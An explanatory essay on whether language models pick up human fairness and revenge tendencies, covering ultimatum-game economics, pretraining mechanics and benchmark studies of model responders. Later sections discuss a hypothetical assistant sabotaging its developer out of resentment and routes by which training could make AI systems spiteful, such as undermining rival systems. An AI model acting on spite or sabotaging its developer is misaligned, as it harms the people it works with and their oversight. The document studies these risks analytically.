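# Do language models inherit fairness and vengeance from human text?

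## What are fairness and vengeance dispositions, and where do people get them?

People regularly turn down deals that would benefit them because the terms seem unfair. They also spend money and effort on hurting someone who wronged them, often without gaining anything. Economists have measured both tendencies since the late 1970s, mostly with short games that strangers play for real money. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people with these tendencies, so they might pick up fairness and vengeance along with grammar and facts. Most of what economists know about these tendencies in people grew out of one game.

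### The ultimatum game

Two strangers have 100 units of money to divide. One, the proposer, names a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each takes the share named. Otherwise, both get nothing. They play only once, and usually neither learns who the other was.

Suppose both players care only about their own money and each knows this about the other. We can solve the game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move, here the responder's. If she is offered *y*, she gets *y* by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so she accepts any offer of 1 or more and is indifferent at 0. The proposer can work this out in advance, so he offers 1, or even 0, and keeps the rest.

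The responder can do better by announcing that she will refuse anything under 40, provided the proposer believes her. He then offers exactly 40. Offering 39 would earn him nothing, offering 41 would leave him 59 instead of 60, and she would only lose by refusing 40. A pair of strategies like this, in which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone, is a Nash equilibrium. Zamir (2000) notes in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining* that the same construction gives an equilibrium for every possible split of the money.

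The weak spot in her strategy is a threat she never has to carry out. If she were offered 39, rejecting it would cost her 39 and bring her nothing. Her threat is not credible, because a payoff-maximizing player would accept the offer. Game theorists exclude such threats with a stricter requirement called subgame perfection, under which each player's strategy must be a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. "Reject 39" fails that test. Güth and Kocher (2013) show in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that the only equilibria that pass are those in which the responder gets at most the smallest positive amount.

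If the proposer believed her threat, she would get 40 units instead of 1. The threat fails only because she would not want to carry it out. A player who would carry it out even when it is no longer in her interest is a committed type, and a proposer who knows he is facing one is better off offering 40.

A responder's threat to refuse a low offer can be credible if she wants something besides money. In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014), Eric van Damme points out that nothing in game theory's axioms requires people to care only about their own part of an outcome. *The role of envy in ultimatum games* (Kirchsteiger, 1994) gives a simple example. Suppose the responder's satisfaction is her own money minus *b* times the proposer's money, where *b* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much his gain bothers her.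 If he offers *y* out of 100, she gets *y* − *b*(100 − *y*) from accepting and 0 from refusing, so she refuses whenever *y* is below 100*b*/(1 + *b*). That limit is 20 when *b* is 0.25 and about 33 when *b* is 0.5. Refusing an offer below the limit is her best move at the time, so her threat is credible even if she never announces it.

### What people do

Werner Güth ran the first ultimatum bargaining experiment with a grant of 1,000 German marks, and Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published the results in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. According to Falk's summary in *Bargaining experiments*, 21 pairs divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. The average offer was 37 percent of the sum, and seven of the 21 proposers offered half. A week later, with experienced players, the average fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21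 offers.

Thousands of experiments since have replicated the basic finding. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers typically offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders almost always accept that much. Sources differ on how steeply acceptance falls below that level. Güth and Kocher report that it approaches zero quite quickly for offers under 20 percent, while *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports that responders in industrial societies reject such offers 40 to 60 percent of the time. Both rejection rates are far too high to attribute to slips or confusion. Small stakes don't explain the rejections either. Lisa Cameron ran the game in Indonesia with stakes as high as 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income, and Falk reports that responders' rejections did not depend on the stakes.

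These refusals change which offers earn proposers the most. In American sessions of a four-country experiment that Zamir ran with Alvin Roth and others, proposers offered 300 of 1,000 points fifteen times, and responders accepted four of those offers. A proposer kept 700 points when the offer was accepted and nothing when it was refused, so these offers earned proposers about 187 points on average. The even split earned the most. In Jerusalem, a student who understood backward induction perfectly earned less than anyone else. Visibly upset, he complained to Zamir that he had made no money because the other players were all stupid, and asked how anyone could prefer zero to a positive amount.

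Almost all of this early work used university students, a narrow sample. Henrich and colleagues took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamelara, whale hunters in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders rejected only one of 21 offers, although more than three quarters were below 30 percent. Tsimané responders in Bolivia rejected none of 70. Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, responders rejected 24 percent of all offers and 43 percent of those at 20 percent or less. Some of these rates are based on very few cases (several groups had only one low offer), so they are hard to compare.

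A second round of fieldwork, reported in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006), tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations, with a day's local wage at stake. Every responder decided in advance whether to accept each possible offer, so the study collected data even on offers nobody made. Overall, 56.5 percent of responders rejected an offer of 10 percent, but the rate was below 15 percent in five societies and above 60 percent in four others. The offer that would have earned a proposer the most was 10 percent in eight of the populations and 50 percent in two. In all 15, rejections became more common as offers approached zero.

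Refusing an offer is one form of costly punishment, which means paying to reduce the payoff of someone who broke a norm. The same fieldwork also tested punishment by a bystander, who watched one player divide money with a second player who had no say. The bystander had half a day's wage and could give up a fifth of it to take three times that amount from the divider. Two thirds of bystanders were willing to pay when the divider gave nothing. The share again varied widely, from around 28 percent among the Tsimané and the Hadza to over 90 percent among the Gusii and the Maragoli, both farming peoples in Kenya.

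Economists have found a third form in public goods games, where members of a group choose how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. When players can pay to fine each other, they often fine those who contribute little. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* cites a version in which players punished about as much as before, even though nobody could see the fines until after the final round and so the fines could not improve anyone's behaviour during the game.

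### Telling the motives apart

A responder who rejects a 90–10 split might be doing any of several things that ordinary language doesn't clearly distinguish. The terms below differ in what triggers the behaviour and what the person wants to achieve.

| Term | What sets it off | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness concern | A lopsided split, whatever produced it | A more even split, or at least no part in an uneven one |
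| Retaliation | Something the other player did earlier | Harm to that player, or an end to cooperation with them, for any reason |
| Grudge | An earlier wrong, though the other player has returned to cooperation | The same as retaliation, continued |
| Vengefulness | A wrong | The wrongdoer's loss for its own sake, apart from any deterrent effect |
| Spite | Nothing the other player did | The other player's loss, even at a cost to oneself |

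Retaliation and grudges are patterns of behavior that an observer can see in a record of moves. The other three are motives, and the same behavior can come from more than one of them, so experimenters change the game to tell them apart.

Responders in the ultimatum game accept a 9–1 split more readily when the proposer isn't responsible for it, either because it resulted from chance or because the rules forced an unfair offer (van Damme, in van Damme and colleagues). If people cared only about how the money was divided, they would respond the same way when the proposer chose the split freely, so their refusals are partly a response to that choice.

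In *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 1999), proposers never found out how the responder had answered an unequal offer, so responders could not teach them a lesson by rejecting it. Responders still rejected at high rates, though less often than in a control group whose proposers did find out. The difference between the groups roughly measures the wish to teach proposers a lesson. The remaining rejections could come from distaste for the split or satisfaction at the proposer's loss, and this design cannot distinguish between the two.

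Punishment by bystanders is more contested. In *Do humans really punish altruistically*, victims of unfair treatment punished the person responsible, but witnesses did not, and the witnesses' feelings looked more like envy of the gains than moral anger. The paper attributes earlier results to people misjudging in advance how angry they will be. That objection partly applies to the bystander figures from the fieldwork, since those players also had to decide before hearing what the divider had done, although their decisions were binding and cost them real money.

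Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, sorted people by whether they tend to match others' contributions or contribute little and benefit from them, and found that this disposition was also unrelated to how they punished. Some rejections fit none of the five terms. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders refused offers *above* half about as often as stingy ones. In those societies a large unsolicited gift puts the receiver in debt and in a subordinate position, and Henrich and colleagues think the players had the same worry about large offers in the game.

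### Where the dispositions come from

The usual account starts with people who are committed to refusing low offers. Suppose one responder accepts anything and another has a temper that makes her refuse any offer below 40. If proposers can tell them apart, they offer the first 1 and the second 40, so the hot-tempered responder gets forty times as much without having to refuse anything. The economist Robert Frank made this case in *Passions within Reason* (1988), arguing that anger can benefit people by making others believe threats that a calm, calculating person would not carry out. If payoffs in such encounters translate into surviving children, natural selection favours the temper. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari formalised the idea in 1992 with a model in which evolution shapes what players want and the players then choose their own moves. In 2000 Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund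 used a model to show that fair splits can evolve when proposers have some information about which offers a responder accepted before.

All of this depends on proposers knowing which responder has the temper. If they can't tell, both responders get the same offers, and the one with the temper only loses whatever she turns down. The theory therefore has trouble explaining refusals between anonymous strangers, since nobody will hear of them. A common reply is that selection produced an emotion, which people feel in a laboratory just as they would in a village where news of a refusal spreads. Fehr and Henrich (2003) examine this issue in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, using "strong reciprocity" to mean repaying gifts and punishing norm violations even in one-off anonymous encounters. In a rival line of models, which Henrich and colleagues favour, the benefit goes to the group, because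 norms of sharing can survive attempts to exploit them where enough people punish. Their data fit this reasonably well, since populations with more bystander punishment also gave more away in a game where the recipient could not refuse.

People also learn these norms from one another. A shared inborn temper would not by itself explain why nearly every Tsimané responder accepts an offer that most responders elsewhere reject. In the 2006 fieldwork, differences between populations accounted for about a third of the variation in the lowest offer a person would accept. Adding age, sex, schooling, income and wealth explained only about seven percentage points more. In the earlier study, how much a society's members gain from working together and how much they trade in markets jointly explained 68 percent of the variation in average offers. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players asked themselves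 what familiar situation the new game resembled and then did what was customary in that situation.

Adults can pick up a new norm within an afternoon, at least when making offers. Eyal Winter and Zamir had people play dozens of rounds in a population that secretly included computer programs. In a group of 20 people with no programs, the average offer over the last ten rounds was 42 percent. In another group of 20, the experimenters gradually added programs that made and accepted offers of around 15 percent, and the average human offer fell to 29 percent. With programs that insisted on nearly equal shares, it rose to 49 percent.

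### Language models as a different case

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of one. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the program works through a very large body of mostly human text and predicts each token from the ones before it. An algorithm compares these predictions with the actual text and adjusts the program's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. The resulting base model continues text, so given the first half of a quarrel, it produces a plausible second half. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, using examples of good answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, or rewards for completing tasks.

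Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text well, not for refusing a bad offer, and no proposer learns to treat the model with more respect. But the text is full of people who walked out on insulting terms or ruined themselves getting even, and a model that predicts such people well may end up acting like them when someone puts it in their position. An inherited disposition is a tendency that a model has because its training text shows it, not because acting on it brought the model better results. The model would have the disposition that the human history above produced, without having gone through that history. On the usual account, the disposition benefited people because others knew about it and adjusted their offers. A model might refuse bad offers without having a reputation for it, so it is an open question whether anyone would need to treat its disposition as a commitment.

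Refusal rates also vary between human populations, so a model has no single rate to copy. A model that turned down most offers of 10 percent would resemble responders in some of those 15 populations but behave very differently from the Tsimané.

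## How could learning to predict text produce a tendency to refuse or retaliate?

Suppose a novel in the training text has a scene where a man offers his sister a tenth of their late father's estate, and she turns him down. During pretraining, the model gives each possible continuation a probability. The training algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the continuation in the novel. (The real calculation goes token by token, but we can treat the refusal as a single step.) If the model gave the refusal a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.6, it would have been 0.51. The algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so the model gives refusals a slightly higher probability in similar scenes. The loss doesn't include the money the sister gave up by refusing.

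Now take 100 such scenes, so alike that the model can't tell them apart, and suppose 40 of them end in refusal. If the model gives refusal the same probability *p* every time, its average loss is

−0.4 ln *p* − 0.6 ln(1 − *p*)

The average loss is lowest at *p* = 0.4, where it is about 0.67. A model that gave refusal a 1 percent chance, because refusing gains the character nothing, would have an average loss of about 1.85. Pretraining therefore moves the model towards the rate at which characters refuse, whether or not they gain anything by it. The model learns refusals that leave the character worse off in the same way that it learns any other regularity, such as letters ending with a signature.

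Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that, with enough data and training, the probabilities a model gives to continuations approach their frequencies in its training text. If that text is representative of people, the probabilities also approach how often people in general would write those continuations. The paper compared base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and chats with AI systems. The base models predicted real human replies about as well as their own output, while the post-trained versions predicted the human replies much less well.

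So far the model only predicts text, but its predictions become actions when someone connects it to a game. Software draws a continuation at random according to the model's probabilities and treats it as a move, without checking whether the move is a good idea. If the model predicts a 40 percent probability that the character refuses, the model has a 40 percent chance of refusing.

### A rule for refusing

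Human refusals are regular enough for a short formula to describe many of them. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones behind. If a player gets *x* and the other player gets *y*, the player's satisfaction is

*U* = *x* − *a* · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *g* · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

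The weight *a* measures how much the player minds being behind, and *g* measures how much the player minds being ahead. Economists often call these weights envy and guilt. The theory requires *g* to be at least 0, below 1 and no larger than *a*. Kirchsteiger's envious responder minded every unit the proposer received, but this player minds only the gap between their payoffs.

Let the total be 1 and the offer *s*, with *s* below one half. If the responder accepts, she has *s* and the proposer has 1 − *s*, so she is behind by 1 − 2*s* and her satisfaction is *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). If she rejects, both have nothing, there is no gap, and her satisfaction is 0. She rejects when accepting is worse than that:

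*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) < 0
*s*(1 + 2*a*) < *a*
*s* < *a*/(1 + 2*a*)

With *a* = 0.5, she rejects any offer under 0.5/2, or 25 percent. With *a* = 1 the limit is 1/3, about 33 percent, and with *a* = 4 it is 44 percent. The limit stays below one half however large *a* gets. She also accepts any offer of half or more, because *g* is below 1 and her guilt at being ahead is therefore never enough to outweigh the money she would lose by rejecting.

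To match the results of ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have *a* = 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1, and 10 percent have 4. In that population, 70 percent of responders reject an offer of 20 percent, 40 percent reject an offer of 30 percent, and 10 percent reject an offer of 40 percent.

A model trained on text by and about these people could learn those three rejection rates as a three-row table, without ever computing how it feels about a gap. Reading a motive into a fitted value of *a* is therefore risky. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the formula to language models' choices in 56 game settings and got lower envy weights and higher guilt weights than people have. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had models play each version of the game 100 times and calculated *a* from the offers they accepted. This method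 gives a value of *a* for any player with a cutoff, even a program whose only instruction is "refuse anything under 25 percent", which would get *a* = 0.5.

A second game can help distinguish a memorised rule from a dislike of unequal outcomes. Suppose several responders see the same low offer and any of them can take it. If another responder is going to accept, refusing no longer prevents the unequal outcome, so the formula implies that even a very envious responder should accept. People behave roughly this way. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept nothing by the fifth round. A player who dislikes unequal outcomes would lower its limit once it had rivals, while a player with a memorised cutoff would go on refusing. Fehr and Schmidt propose a similar test for people, in which someone's weights are estimated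 from one game and used to predict their choices in another. The test is weaker for a language model because its training text may describe the second game too.

The formula also leaves out intentions, as Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge. It predicts the same response to a 90–10 split whether a person or chance produced it. Human responders accept the split more readily when it came from chance, and a model that imitated them well would do the same.

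### How context selects a character

As a second example, suppose the 40 percent who reject an offer of 30 percent are fairness-minded characters in the training text who always reject such an offer, while the other 60 percent always accept it. If the model knows only the offer, it should predict rejection 40 percent of the time.

Suppose the character first says, "Do you take me for a fool?" Fairness-minded characters say something like this 30 percent of the time, and the others 3 percent. Out of 1,000 characters, 400 are fairness-minded, and 120 of them say the line. Of the other 600, 18 say it. Of these 138 characters, the 120 who are fairness-minded reject the offer. The predicted rejection rate therefore rises from 40 to about 87 percent, though the offer is the same and nothing inside the model has changed.

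This is Bayes' rule. The odds before the line (40 to 60), multiplied by how much more likely one kind of character is to write the line than the other (ten times), give the odds after it (400 to 60). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real models follow this pattern. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, up to 128 sample answers in the style of a particular persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same style. The probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. A Bayesian formula fitted to part of the data predicted the probabilities in the rest with a correlation of 0.98. But each new example had less effect than simple multiplication would suggest. In the example above, a second indignant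 line should raise the rejection rate to 98.5 percent, but a real model's rate would probably rise less. The study also used yes-or-no questions about personality, which are very different from bargaining.

A language model can learn to imitate different characters without anyone labeling them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small network on 10,000 artificial encyclopedia articles by three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The articles had no author labels, but after five tokens Andreas could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98 percent accuracy. When he set that activity to the average for one type of author, 89 percent of the network's output matched that type. The network as a whole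 held none of the three sets of beliefs, since its articles contradicted one another.

Andreas also describes an experiment on real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon reviews, and a single unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, although the training data left out the star ratings. Setting that unit high or low made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. The network had learned to represent the writer's attitude because doing so helped it predict the next word. Indignation at a bad offer should be just as useful for prediction, so a model may learn to represent that too.

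Retaliation can arise in the same way. If one character has cheated another earlier in a story, the victim is more likely to strike back, and a model that has learned this pattern will predict it. The betrayal also stays in the model's context after the cheater starts cooperating again. This could produce a grudge, but the renewed cooperation is in the context too, and many stories end in reconciliation. Whether the model predicts more retaliation or reconciliation depends on how similar stories in the training text usually continue.

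Predicting how people refuse or retaliate requires the model to represent more than one person. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a capable predictor has to model a writer's situation, including how people affect one another, because what the writer writes depends on it. The same model can therefore write both the stingy proposer and the furious responder in one scene, and it would be odd to call either the model's true character.

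Chatbots speak mostly as one character, the assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters and post-training as selecting and refining the assistant. They suggest that if the assistant character believes people have mistreated it, the model might portray it as resentful, and it might even sabotage its developer out of vengeance. They infer this possibility from their account and report no case of it.

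### Four routes to spite

Imitation is only one way for an AI system to become vengeful. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. Their definition is broad and covers vengefulness as well as unprovoked malice. They describe four ways in which training could produce it:

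- Spite can work as a commitment device that makes others give in, as in Frank's account of anger, so training that rewards good outcomes favours it.
- Spite can raise a system's score directly. If developers keep only the best performer in a group, each system gains by making the others do worse.
- A system can imitate spite or infer it from human behaviour. If it learns from someone who often retaliates for no benefit, a spiteful goal is a simple way to match what that person does.
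- A system can generalise badly from something else it learned, for example by turning a useful habit of deterrence into punishment far out of proportion.

Pretraining is a form of imitation. Macé and colleagues consider a system that learns from human demonstrations, and a large body of human text amounts to a very large set of them, though many are invented.

Imitation and the commitment device sustain refusal in different ways. If proposers can't see that a player is disposed to refuse low offers, the disposition only loses that player money, so a training process that rewards earnings would gradually weaken it. Macé and colleagues note the same result in models of how preferences evolve, where selection does not favour preferences about other players' outcomes if those players can't observe them. A model that learns by imitation isn't penalised for the money it gives up by refusing a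 low offer, so training keeps reinforcing refusal as long as characters in the text refuse.

Selection has a gap too, because it creates no pressure to soften a punishment that is never carried out. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with the grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player cheats once and then never cooperating again. If everyone fears the punishment, nobody cheats, so the harm it would do never shows up in training. Text, however, has many examples of what happens after someone cheats, and in many of them the feud goes on until everyone has lost.

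Human revenge is also poorly suited to deterrence. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review by Joshua Conrad Jackson, Virginia Choi and Michele Gelfand, which found that people setting a punishment pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another one. A model that accurately copied this behaviour would be copying punishment that is only loosely connected to any benefit even when people do it.

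If a system learns to refuse or retaliate by imitation, an obvious remedy is to filter what it imitates, as Macé and colleagues suggest. They also consider whether a less spiteful system would get worse deals from others, which depends on whether the others notice the change.

### Text is a biased record of conduct

Kang and colleagues assume that text is representative of human behaviour when they say a base model's predictions approach that behaviour. For refusal and revenge, it almost certainly isn't. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports word frequencies in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" about 725,000 times and "hugged" about 610,000 times. "Was late" was roughly 15 times as common as "was on time". This is because people leave out what everyone can assume and write about what is unusual or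 important to them.

Similarly, a buyer who stormed out makes a better story than a sale in which both sides thought the price was fair, so people are more likely to write about it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that language models can partly correct for this kind of bias but still tend to reflect the biases in their training text.

Gordon and Van Durme also expect the bias to differ between genres. Revenge, for example, is common in fiction, and Ohio State University's *Our Research* page calls vengeance on people who deserve it "a central trope within narratives". Ohio State's Matthew Grizzard led a study in which people got more enjoyment from stories where the villain is punished than from stories where the villain is forgiven. Neuroscience News' *Revenge is more enjoyable than forgiveness; at least in stories* quotes him as saying that people find the punishment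 fun even when it is more than the villain deserves. The same people found the forgiveness stories more meaningful, so both kinds of story have readers.

Sermons, advice columns and parenting books mostly advise against revenge. Opinions about milder sanctions vary between countries. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* found that people in richer countries tended to consider gossip about an offender more appropriate and physical confrontation less appropriate. A model trained mostly on text from rich countries would learn more of their norms for responding to offenders than of other countries' norms.

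People often respond to wrongs less dramatically than characters in fiction and less forgivingly than advice recommends. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, collected 1,507 reports of norm violations from 257 people during their daily lives. People were more likely to confront the offender when they were the victim, had more power or valued the offender more. They were more likely to gossip when the offence was severe, and when they had less power or felt disgust. The ultimatum game has no option for gossip, so a responder who would normally complain to a friend has to either accept the offer or reject it and leave both players with nothing.

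A further complication is that textbooks and research papers describe the laboratory games themselves. A prompt that mentions a proposer, a responder and 100 dollars resembles an economics text more than a family quarrel. The most likely continuation might be a derivation showing that the responder should accept any positive amount, which would lead the model to accept a low offer, or a report that real people reject low offers, which would lead it to refuse. Rejections made the game famous, so writers probably mention them more often than acceptances like those of the Tsimané.

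These differences change the numbers in the mixture example. Suppose 60 percent of characters in revenge fiction are fairness-minded, compared with 10 percent of people in advice columns. In both genres, a fairness-minded person is still ten times as likely as anyone else to say the indignant line. After that line, the predicted rejection rate is about 94 percent in the fiction and 53 percent in the advice columns. To learn how much each genre contributes to a real model, researchers would have to change the pretraining text and keep everything else the same.

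### Knowledge, a default and a preference

A model could learn three different things from this text, and a single refusal in an ultimatum game doesn't show which of them it has learned.

Learning to predict text could give a model knowledge of how people act. A model with this knowledge could estimate how many American students, or how many Machiguenga farmers, would reject an offer of 20 percent in the ultimatum game. It could still accept every offer itself, just as an economist can know the rejection rates and take the money. Pretraining teaches this knowledge most directly because predicting what people write depends on it.

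The model could also have a default way of acting when a prompt makes it the responder without describing its character. In a base model, this default is just the mix of characters the model produces in response to such a prompt, so small changes in wording can shift it. Post-training can make the default steadier by training the model to speak as the same assistant in every conversation.

A preference for revenge would involve much more than prediction requires. A model with this preference would look for another way to hurt a cheat if it could no longer reject the offer, even if the cheat never found out who was responsible. It would act similarly in games that look nothing like those in its training text. Andreas argues that when a model learns from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold any of them, because the beliefs belong to whichever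 character it is simulating. A wish for revenge could likewise belong to one character and disappear with the next prompt. Post-training might change that. In its summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect preferences to last, since an agent that wants something will usually try to keep wanting it. A default lacks this protection, so a developer could change it with more training, or a user could change it with a different prompt. A model's choices in games often fit either a preference or a default, which is one reason researchers also look inside models for states that resemble anger.

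## Do language models turn down unfair offers?

For the first large test, reported in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) wrote short scenarios in which the responder was a character. In one, Mr. Wagner receives $10 and offers $4 of it to Ms. Huang. The text stopped just before her answer, and they recorded how likely each model was to continue with "accept" or "reject". They did this for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and for 10,000 pairs of names.

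The most capable of the five OpenAI models tested, text-davinci-002, came close to the human pattern. Its characters almost always accepted offers of $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. In the smaller models, the acceptance rate barely changed with the size of the offer, so a character was about as likely to accept $0 as half the money.

The names also mattered. text-davinci-002 had a woman accept $2 from a man about 20 percent of the time, and a man accept $2 from a woman about 60 percent of the time. Studies of people sometimes find gender differences in this game, but not consistent ones. Because the model was predicting what each character would do, this tests its knowledge of how people respond, or at least of how people write about it, rather than how the model itself responds by default.

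Newer models can partly predict which offers people will accept. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed models the choices that a real person had made in other economic games on the platform MobLab, then asked them to predict the lowest offer out of $100 that this person would accept. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol missed by $14 on average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by $16 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by $18. Those are large errors, since nearly all human cutoffs should lie between $0 and $50. GPT 5.6 Sol was much more accurate for the group as a whole. Its predicted cutoffs would need to shift by only $3.40 on average to match the real distribution.

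The models matched human choices less closely when they were given nobody to imitate and were told only that they were players in an economics game. Averaged over all the games in the benchmark, GPT 5.6 Sol's choices were then about 25 points out of 100 away from the human distribution, compared with 13 when it was given a person's earlier choices. So a model can predict fairly well how a group of responders will behave and still play differently from them by default.

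### The lowest offer a model will accept

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models with no assigned persona for the lowest share they would accept. The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, and the proposer was either a person or another AI. The model played for itself in half the versions and advised a human responder in the other half. It had to write a short rationale before giving its number. They ran each combination about 50 times. In separate prompts, the same models acted as proposers.

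The table below gives averages over all stakes and pairings. The human cutoff is the average for the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, and the human offers are the typical range that Güth and Kocher report.

| Player | Lowest share accepted | Share offered as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 16.5% | 33.1% |
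| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 62.3% |
| People | about 22% | 40–50% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model maximises its payoff, so it accepts almost any offer and gives away almost nothing when it proposes. GPT-5 mini is the clearest example, as the lowest offer it accepts is near zero at every stake. In "human mode", a model refuses low offers and proposes something close to an even split. In "altruistic mode", which appears mainly among proposers, it gives away much more than half. Most models moved between patterns when the stake or the players changed.

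Some of these shifts are hard to explain by a dislike of unequal outcomes. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder's cutoff is a share of the total that doesn't depend on the size of the total. But when Llama 3.3 70B played for itself against another AI, its cutoff rose from about 2 percent of $10 to about 53 percent of $10,000, according to Araujo and Uhlig's regression. Against a human proposer, its cutoff fell from about 7 percent to almost zero. No single envy weight *a* can describe both patterns. The smaller Llama model's cutoff was at least half in every pairing except when it played for itself against another AI, where it was much lower.

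The models also differed in how they responded to human proposers. A responder that cared about intentions, as people do, might be stricter with a person than with a program. When the proposer was human, the cutoff was about 6 points higher for DeepSeek and about 13 points higher for the small Llama, but about 15 points lower for the large Llama and about 3 points lower for Gemma.

The answers were far from random, though. For four of the six models, the stake and the players' identities explained more than half of the variation in cutoffs. A developer could predict a model's cutoff quite well by testing it in the exact situation where it would be used, but the model's average in the table would be a poor guide.

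### Does human text explain the human-like pattern?

Araujo and Uhlig suggest in their introduction that models may refuse low offers because human text dominates their training data, but they don't test this. All six models learned from large amounts of human text, yet their average cutoffs run from 0.2 to 46.7 percent. Training on human text alone can't explain this range, so something else must determine whether a model acts on what it learned from that text.

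A more flexible version, in which the prompt selects a character, fits better. A request for economic advice might produce a textbook author who accepts any positive amount, while a direct question to the model might produce someone with more pride. That would explain why changing a few words can move a cutoff by 20 points or more. But this version could explain almost any result after the fact, including the opposite one, so the shifts in this experiment are weak evidence for it.

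The paper also considers a "parrot mode", in which a model repeats what its training text contained about the experiments. Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the written rationales that this plays little or no role. The rationales are weak evidence for that, partly because a model can reproduce a familiar cutoff without mentioning its source. Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn that the rationales don't reliably show what produced a number, and some rationales get the theory wrong, for example by calling the game zero-sum.

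The researchers suggest that the altruistic pattern has a different cause, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is a kind of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer. They think it may have made some models too polite to bargain. This is plausible, but every model in the study had already gone through post-training, so separating the two causes would require giving the same prompts to a base model and to the assistant built from it.

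### Fixed offers, and a payment for refusing

A cutoff that a model states in advance might not match its response to an actual offer. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) therefore gave responders nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, repeating each one many times. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and all but one answered without extended reasoning.

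In the ordinary game, the models ranged from accepting every offer to refusing every offer. The table shows the usual response of four of these models, with GPT-5 mini's responses inferred from Araujo and Uhlig's data. For people, it gives the rejection rates in Fehr and Schmidt's population.

| Responder | Offer of 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Fehr and Schmidt's population) | 70% reject | 70% reject | 40% reject | 10% reject | none reject |
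| Gemma 2 9B | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Qwen2.5 7B | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Qwen3 14B | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Qwen3 8B | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| GPT-5 mini | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The rates at which real people reject unfair offers depend on who is playing, and in some of the societies Henrich and colleagues studied they were far lower than in this table.

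Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B responded like individual people with cutoffs of about a third and a quarter, respectively. Unlike a person, Gemma 2 refused nearly every offer, even an equal split, which no amount of envy can explain. A Mistral model the same size as the one Araujo and Uhlig tested had a cutoff of about 50, close to the 46.7 they found, so at least one result was similar under a quite different method.

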